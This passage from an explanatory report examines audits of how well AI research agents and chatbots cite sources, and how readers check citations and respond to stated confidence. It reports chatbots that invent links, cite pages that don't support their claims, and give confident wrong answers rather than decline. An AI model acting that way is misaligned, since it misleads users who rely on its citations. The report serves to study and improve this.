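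The low support comes partly from the scoring rules, such as the one that applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an agent writes three sentences about the bridge and cites the museum's page only for the last one. If the page supports only that sentence, the score under this rule is 33%, while a rule that tied the citation to its own sentence would give 100%. Neither rule is clearly right, because writers sometimes use one citation for a whole paragraph.

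The study also scores each claim-source pair separately. If a sentence gives the opening date and the length of construction, and cites a different page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence. Both citations may then fail, even though the two pages together support it.

The judge model can also make errors. It had to fail a citation when it was uncertain, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. It saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, fewer than 1,000 words, when checking the topic. The researchers don't state this limit for the support check, but a support judge with the same limit would reject good citations whenever the evidence came later in the page.

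An audit's result depends as much on the measure as on the rules. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's open-source research system AI-Q on 50 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a common test of such systems. Its citation precision was 87.6%, but its citation recall was 64.5%. Unlike precision, recall counts claims that need a citation but don't have one. A vendor and a critic could therefore accurately quote different figures for the same system.

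The effect of search depth should also be interpreted with care. Support fell as Onweller and colleagues let agents make more tool calls, but unevenly for GPT-5.4. Its support dropped from 79% to 46% between 2 and 10 calls, declined slowly to 37% at 100, and then dropped to 17% at 150. Support fell more steadily for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that makes two calls has little to cite, so its score probably rests on few citations.

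GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls, but only 17% to 37% at 70 to 150 calls in the depth test. Something other than depth must therefore affect the score, such as the questions or the instructions. The results are a good reason for a developer to test several search limits on the actual product, but they don't show that searching less would improve it.

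### Finding where an error began

Many research systems consist of several agents, each a model with its own task. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. An error in the report may have started with any of them. Hirsch and colleagues trace errors by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. They distinguish four kinds of error, which the bridge can illustrate:

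- The agent writes 1934 although its input gives 1932 (hallucination).
- The agent repeats a date from a note that has no source (reliance on uncited input).
- The agent takes the date from a cited note but leaves out the citation (uncited output).
- The agent combines facts from two pages but cites only one (insufficient citations).

The tracing starts with an unsupported sentence in the final report. If the orchestrator's input supports the sentence and its citations are complete, the method moves back to the agent that wrote that input and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page.

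In August 2026 they reported results for three open-source systems on 20 questions. Each system used different models. TrajectoryKit ran OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b throughout, while MS-Agent used GPT-5 as the orchestrator and smaller GPT-5 models for other tasks.

| System and agent | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of the final report's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q: researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
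| AI-Q: orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent: reporter, which writes the chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the method traced far fewer of the final errors to the researcher. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. A developer who fixed only the orchestrator might then find that the researcher's error remains.

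The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages, which ordinary software could catch. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic cited to a page that didn't contain it.

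Agents that summarised one page at a time made the fewest errors, while AI-Q's summaries of several pages had errors in 62% of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. Both changes take little effort and are worth trying, but the standard errors on recall were about 4 points, so the improvement in recall could be due to chance.

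The method depends on a judge model, GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences. It also requires a full record of what each agent received, and such records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 38% of 24 research systems released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Audits of news and election answers

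News is a useful subject for an audit because the auditor can often know the right source in advance. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok-3. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the article in the first three results.

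The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and often gave a wrong answer instead. Some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Licensing content to an AI company did not guarantee publishers accurate citations. The tools are now old, but the test is easy to repeat and doesn't require judging whether a source supports a claim.

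Audits of political answers usually count several faults together, so their headline figures should be broken down by type of fault. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, though for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media. Citing such an outlet is a fault if the chatbot relies on it for the facts, but not if the citation is there to show what a government claims.

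Forum AI also found that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Length may explain part of this, because longer answers have more citations and more claims that could be wrong. Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers, and an independent check of the grades would make all these figures more convincing.

A citation can also support a claim but omit something the reader needs to know about the source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (September 2026) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An auditor who checks only whether the cited pages support the claims would miss this problem, so an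 audit of political answers should also record who publishes each source. NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells labels that provide this information.

Some audits test whether a chatbot repeats false claims rather than testing its citations. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that ten chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of NewsGuard's August 2025 tests. A year earlier, they had declined to answer 31% of the time, but after gaining web search they never declined. Search gave them pages to cite, including some that propagandists had planted.

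A year later, a similar test had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which NPR put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show how much chatbots improved. The chatbots' failure rate alone also doesn't show whether an ordinary search would have been safer, but NPR measured how often ordinary search results exposed users to the false stories unchallenged. Chatbots did this less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did it more often than ordinary results.

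## What readers do with citations and stated confidence

An audit can show how often a product's citations support its claims, but most readers never see one. A citation helps them only if they open the source or can rely on someone else who has.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app track it in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those results pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

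The comparison doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking, because questions and long searches produce summaries far more often than searches of one or two words. Clicking was clearly rare, but the 1% could be a little too low because Pew reran the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed, and recorded at most three sources for each.

People click references more when asked to judge an answer, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references. Hover and click rates for references were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, even though the students had checked little.

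*When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. About 95% reported verifying answers some of the time, but people who do so may still check very few answers. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked only 10% of the answers that had any. The experiment counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as a check, so even 10% probably overstates how often people read a source.

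### Whether citations raise trust without support

The 303 participants in that experiment each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people's citations were pages that a Google search had found for the finished answer, and others' were random pages from earlier participants' questions.

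Average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. The estimates behind these figures have standard errors of about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When people checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations.

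Larger studies look at which of two answers people prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a judge model assessed whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning about equally strongly (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). In either case, an answer one unit higher on the study's scale for that type of citation would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

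These are correlations, and something else about the answers could explain them. For example, longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations. But the results give no sign that voters distinguished citations that supported a claim from irrelevant ones.

Researchers judging scientific answers seem to be harder to impress. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. They measured the number of citations in each answer and also their diversity:

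diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations have a diversity of 0 if they all go to one paper and 2 if each goes to a different paper. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

This contradicts Search Arena less than it seems to. Citing a new source usually raises both the number of citations and their diversity. The penalty applies to extra citations that add no diversity, such as citing each of four papers three times instead of once. So researchers may dislike repetition more than long lists of sources.

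In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. Four judge models showed no clear penalty, and swapping the links between references lowered their preference for an answer by only 2 to 4 points. Developers who train on such judges' preferences may therefore fail to discourage a fault that experts notice.

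### How readers respond to stated confidence

Readers who don't check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people and three models that are now old. Each person read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

Participants' estimates were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, they differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better. Participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

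The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high. That doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them spot errors. Wording also had a strong effect. People rated an answer least likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure", more likely with "I am somewhat sure", and most likely with "I am sure". Their estimates were more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal probability, but this result comes from selecting existing ratings where the two happened to match, so it still needs a direct test. Better estimates also didn't help people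 answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

A much larger experiment found weaker effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons, and some stated high or low confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost the same size, although one of the wrong answers recommended five times the correct starting dose of the drug.

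The results probably differ from those of the earlier study because of the design. Someone who reads 40 answers can compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure", but someone who sees a single "high confidence" label has nothing to compare it with. Participants also saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment shows how people react to source icons but not how useful the sources are.

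People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In interviews with eight users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can therefore lead a reader to skip a check that it was meant to prompt.

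### What checking costs

Suppose a research report contains 40 cited claims, and a reader needs three minutes to open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Checking them all takes two hours, which may be longer than researching the question without AI.

Checking a random sample of ten of the 40 claims takes 30 minutes. If four of the 40 are unsupported, the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If ten are unsupported, the chance is 96%. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, about 23% of the best model's citations failed, which is close to ten in 40. Even when the sample includes an unsupported claim, the reader still won't know which of the other 30 claims to believe.

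It is usually better to check the claims the decision depends on. A reader can find them by asking of each claim, "Would I decide differently if this were false?" If there are five, checking them takes 15 minutes. This is worthwhile because if each has a 77% chance of being supported and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are supported is only 27%. But this method won't reveal evidence that the report left out, and someone else may later rely on one of the 35 unchecked claims.

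Skipping a check can also be reasonable. Let t be the time a check takes, p the chance that the claim is unsupported, and h the harm from relying on an unsupported claim, measured in minutes of the reader's time. If a check always catches the problem, it is worthwhile when

p × h > t, or h > t / p

With p = 0.23 and t = 3 minutes, the harm has to exceed 13 minutes. Many everyday questions don't reach that threshold, which may be one reason people so rarely click. If a better display shortened the check to 33 seconds, the threshold would fall to about two and a half minutes.

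### Displays that make checking faster

The 33 seconds comes from an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third read an AI-written explanation of the answer. The table gives the average time per claim and the shares of right and wrong answers that people judged correctly. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from the study's averages.

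| What people saw | Seconds per claim | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Time for 40 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 31 minutes |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 22 minutes |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% | 17 minutes |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, but people who read the explanations accepted almost every answer, which helped only when the answer was right. They also trusted the AI more. The test was harsh because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although some explanations included objections. Explanations written under neutral instructions might mislead people less.

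Showing the passages is the best supported of these designs, but it made people reject more correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs sometimes lacked the evidence. For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article did somewhat better than those with passages, though the difference could be due to chance. A good display would therefore put the passage beside the claim and link to its place in the full source. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also liked quoted excerpts, and preferred to open them within the answer rather than in a pop-up window.

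Highlighting doubtful text has had mixed results. In one earlier experiment described by Warren and colleagues, answers were easier to validate when their parts were highlighted according to how factual they were. In another, highlighting uncertain parts made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Marks on unsupported sentences can only be as accurate as whatever judges the sentences, and readers may assume that unmarked sentences have been verified.

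Other designs link the answer to its evidence in more detail. Sarkar and colleagues describe Traceable Texts, which connects phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source, and "attribution gradients", which split a statement into claims and show evidence for and against each. They also propose their own labels for kinds of support, which have not yet been tested with readers.

An interface could also distinguish claims the model remembered from claims it took from a source. Software can easily group the uncited claims, but it can't yet reliably identify claims that the model remembered and then cited. Some users ask for sources or stated uncertainty in their instructions, but Clark and colleagues point out that chat interfaces give them no way to confirm that the model complied. If a user asked the model to mark what it remembered, the user would have to check those marks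 too.

### Whether a few careful readers are enough

Readers rarely follow up the references in books or encyclopedias either, so it may seem unfair to expect so much checking here. Pew Research Center's data offer slight support for this comparison. Even without an AI summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits, though they were looking for an answer rather than checking a reference.

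The better argument is that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Suppose 1% of readers check a given reference in an encyclopedia article. If 500 people read the article, there is a 99% chance that at least one will check it. That reader can correct any mistake they find for everyone who comes later, and an author who expects this has a reason to be careful.

This works less well for AI answers because a chatbot usually writes each one for a single person. If that person has a 1% chance of checking a citation, the chance that anyone checks it is also 1%. A correction in one conversation doesn't normally reach the next user. A bad citation may not even reduce readers' trust in the system for long. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust in later answers after people had checked a random citation, although there were few such cases.

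Careful readers can still help when many people see the same text, such as a published report or a stored answer to a common question. They need a way to report a bad citation, and the operator has to fix the cause of the error as well as that answer. For private answers, the nearest equivalent is an auditor who checks a sample and publishes the results.
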